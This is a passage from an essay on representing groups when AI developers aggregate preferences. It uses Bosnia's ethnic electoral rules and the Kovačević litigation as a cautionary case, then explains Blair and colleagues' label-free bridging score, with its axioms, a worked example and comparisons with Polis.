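Slaven Kovačević, a political scientist in Sarajevo, complained as a voter that the ethnic and territorial rules kept him from voting for the candidates he wanted. In 2023 a chamber of the court agreed with him, six to one. The Grand Chamber reversed that in June 2025 by ruling the application inadmissible. It found that Kovačević had abused the right to apply, partly through offensive accusations against judges and officials. It also found that he wasn't a victim in the legal sense because, according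 to the court's announcement of the full judgment (2025), his claims aimed at changing the country's constitutional structure, not at "vindicating his individual rights". The Grand Chamber didn't decide whether the rules treat voters fairly, and the ruling for Sejdić and Finci still stands.

Bosnia has not carried out that ruling. During the 2026 election campaign, Slobodna Bosna's *Izraelski list o izborima u BiH* (2026) relayed an Israeli newspaper's report that Jews, who have lived in the country for five centuries, still can't be elected to the Presidency. A working group on changing the constitution and the election law was due to finish by February. Faktor's *Radna grupa za izmjene Ustava i Izbornog zakona BiH zaključuje posao* reported that the group still had two competing proposals in October, and that the delay was attributed to summer, holidays and the campaign.

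The three peoples had just fought a war, so the negotiators in 1995 had a far better reason for their categories than an AI developer is likely to have. Even so, the categories excluded people who didn't fit, and the politicians who would have to change the categories owe their seats to them. A developer can revise a list of groups more easily than a country can amend its constitution. But if the groups could vote on the revision, those that gained from the old list would probably defend it.

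### Letting people choose their own groups

A developer can deal with part of the problem by asking people which groups they belong to, and letting them name several or none, instead of guessing from a surname or photograph. This respects Sen's point that people should decide which of their identities matter. It works well for finding out which people a system serves badly, because respondents have little to gain from a false answer.

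Letting people choose their own label works less well when the label determines the weight of their vote. In the example with two regions, if people could declare their own region and three of the northerners who want A declared themselves southerners, support for A would become 67 out of 77 in the north and 3 out of 23 in the south. The average of the two regions' support would rise to just over 50%, so A would win instead of losing.

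Bosnia has a long-running dispute of this kind, because its constitution relies on what candidates declare. In the Federation, voters of any ethnicity may choose either the Bosniac or the Croat member of the Presidency. Bosniacs outnumber Croats there by about three to one, so if a third of Bosniacs vote in the Croat contest, they outnumber the Croat voters. In July 2026 a Bosnian court upheld the candidacy of a Slaven Kovačević for the Croat seat, after a Croat party had appealed against it. He is apparently the man who had called his ethnicity irrelevant to his case in Strasbourg. Dnevni avaz's *Mujanović nakon odluke Suda BiH* (2026) quotes the political scientist Jasmin Mujanović, who welcomed the court's rejection of "legitimate representation", the idea that the seat should go to someone whom Croats themselves support.

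Both sides have a point. A seat reserved for a group no longer protects it if anyone can claim the group's label and anyone can vote for its representative. But if someone checks who is really a Croat, that person decides what a Croat is. An AI developer who gave votes to self-declared groups would have to accept one of these problems.

### Averaging over every split in the votes

Blair and colleagues avoid labels altogether. In a consultation where people approve or reject many statements, each statement divides the participants into those who approve of it and those who don't. To find out how well a statement x unites people, they look at its approval on both sides of every such division and take the average:

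score(x) = (1/m) × Σ_y b(approval of x among those who approve y, approval of x among the rest; share who approve y)

Here m is the number of statements, and b is a rule for scoring a single division, such as taking the lower of the two approval rates.

They prove that a bridging score has this form if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Additivity:** If the organisers merge two sets of statements, the new score is the average of the two old scores, weighted by the number of statements in each set.
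- **Anonymity:** The score stays the same if people swap their complete ballots.
- **Homogeneity:** The score stays the same if every voter is replaced by the same number of identical copies.

The proof first uses additivity to write the score as an average over single statements y. Anonymity then means that only four numbers can matter for each y: how many people approve both x and y, only x, only y, or neither. Homogeneity means that only the proportions matter, which are the inputs to b.

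Giving regions equal votes violates anonymity, as do other group-level rules with fixed labels, because the result can change when people in different groups swap ballots. Here, people who swap ballots also swap sides in every division, so the result stays the same. This method improves on Polis, which also finds its groups in the votes, because no single partition decides the result.

One version of b multiplies the share of all participants who approve both x and y by the share who approve x but not y, then by four. Blair and colleagues show that averaging this over all statements is equivalent to adding up how often each pair of people who approve x disagree. Suppose 100 people vote on three statements, X, Y and Z. Y has 50 approvals. X has 40, all from people who approve Y. Z also has 40, half of them from people who approve Y. Ten people approve both X and Z.

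| Statement | Approvals | Division by X | Division by Y | Division by Z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Y | 50 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Z | 40 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 |

Z and X have the same number of approvals, but Z scores more than twice as high because its supporters disagree with one another more. Y comes first because it has more supporters. The rule rewards agreement across divisions and uses no information about anyone's identity.

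On the French data from 2007, this version and one based on the lower approval rate both ranked Bayrou first. Both were also more reliable than Polis's ranking when votes were missing. Blair and colleagues hid part of the French data and compared the resulting rankings with those from the full data. Polis's ranking deteriorated noticeably once fewer than half the votes were visible. When they imitated how Polis chooses which statements to show people, its ranking tended to run opposite to the full-data ranking when few votes were visible, while the new rankings stayed stable. In the real Polis consultations they looked at, the median share of visible votes was 15.5%.

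The method protects small groups less than Polis does. Under the version in the table, a division with 1% of people on one side can contribute at most about 0.04 to the average, compared with 1 for an even division. Ten people in a thousand therefore have much less power than they would as a Polis group, where they would have a near-veto. The method also needs votes on many statements. For a single choice between A and B, there are no other divisions to average over, so a developer has to count either persons or labelled groups.

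It also doesn't remove arbitrariness completely, because the result depends on which statements people submit. If a consultation has ten statements and one faction adds ten near-copies of its favourite, the division over that statement rises from 10% of the average to 55%. Blair and colleagues rely on moderators to remove irrelevant statements, and suggest giving less weight to platitudes. Whoever sets those weights, whether a person or a language model, would have some of the power previously held by the person who defined the groups.
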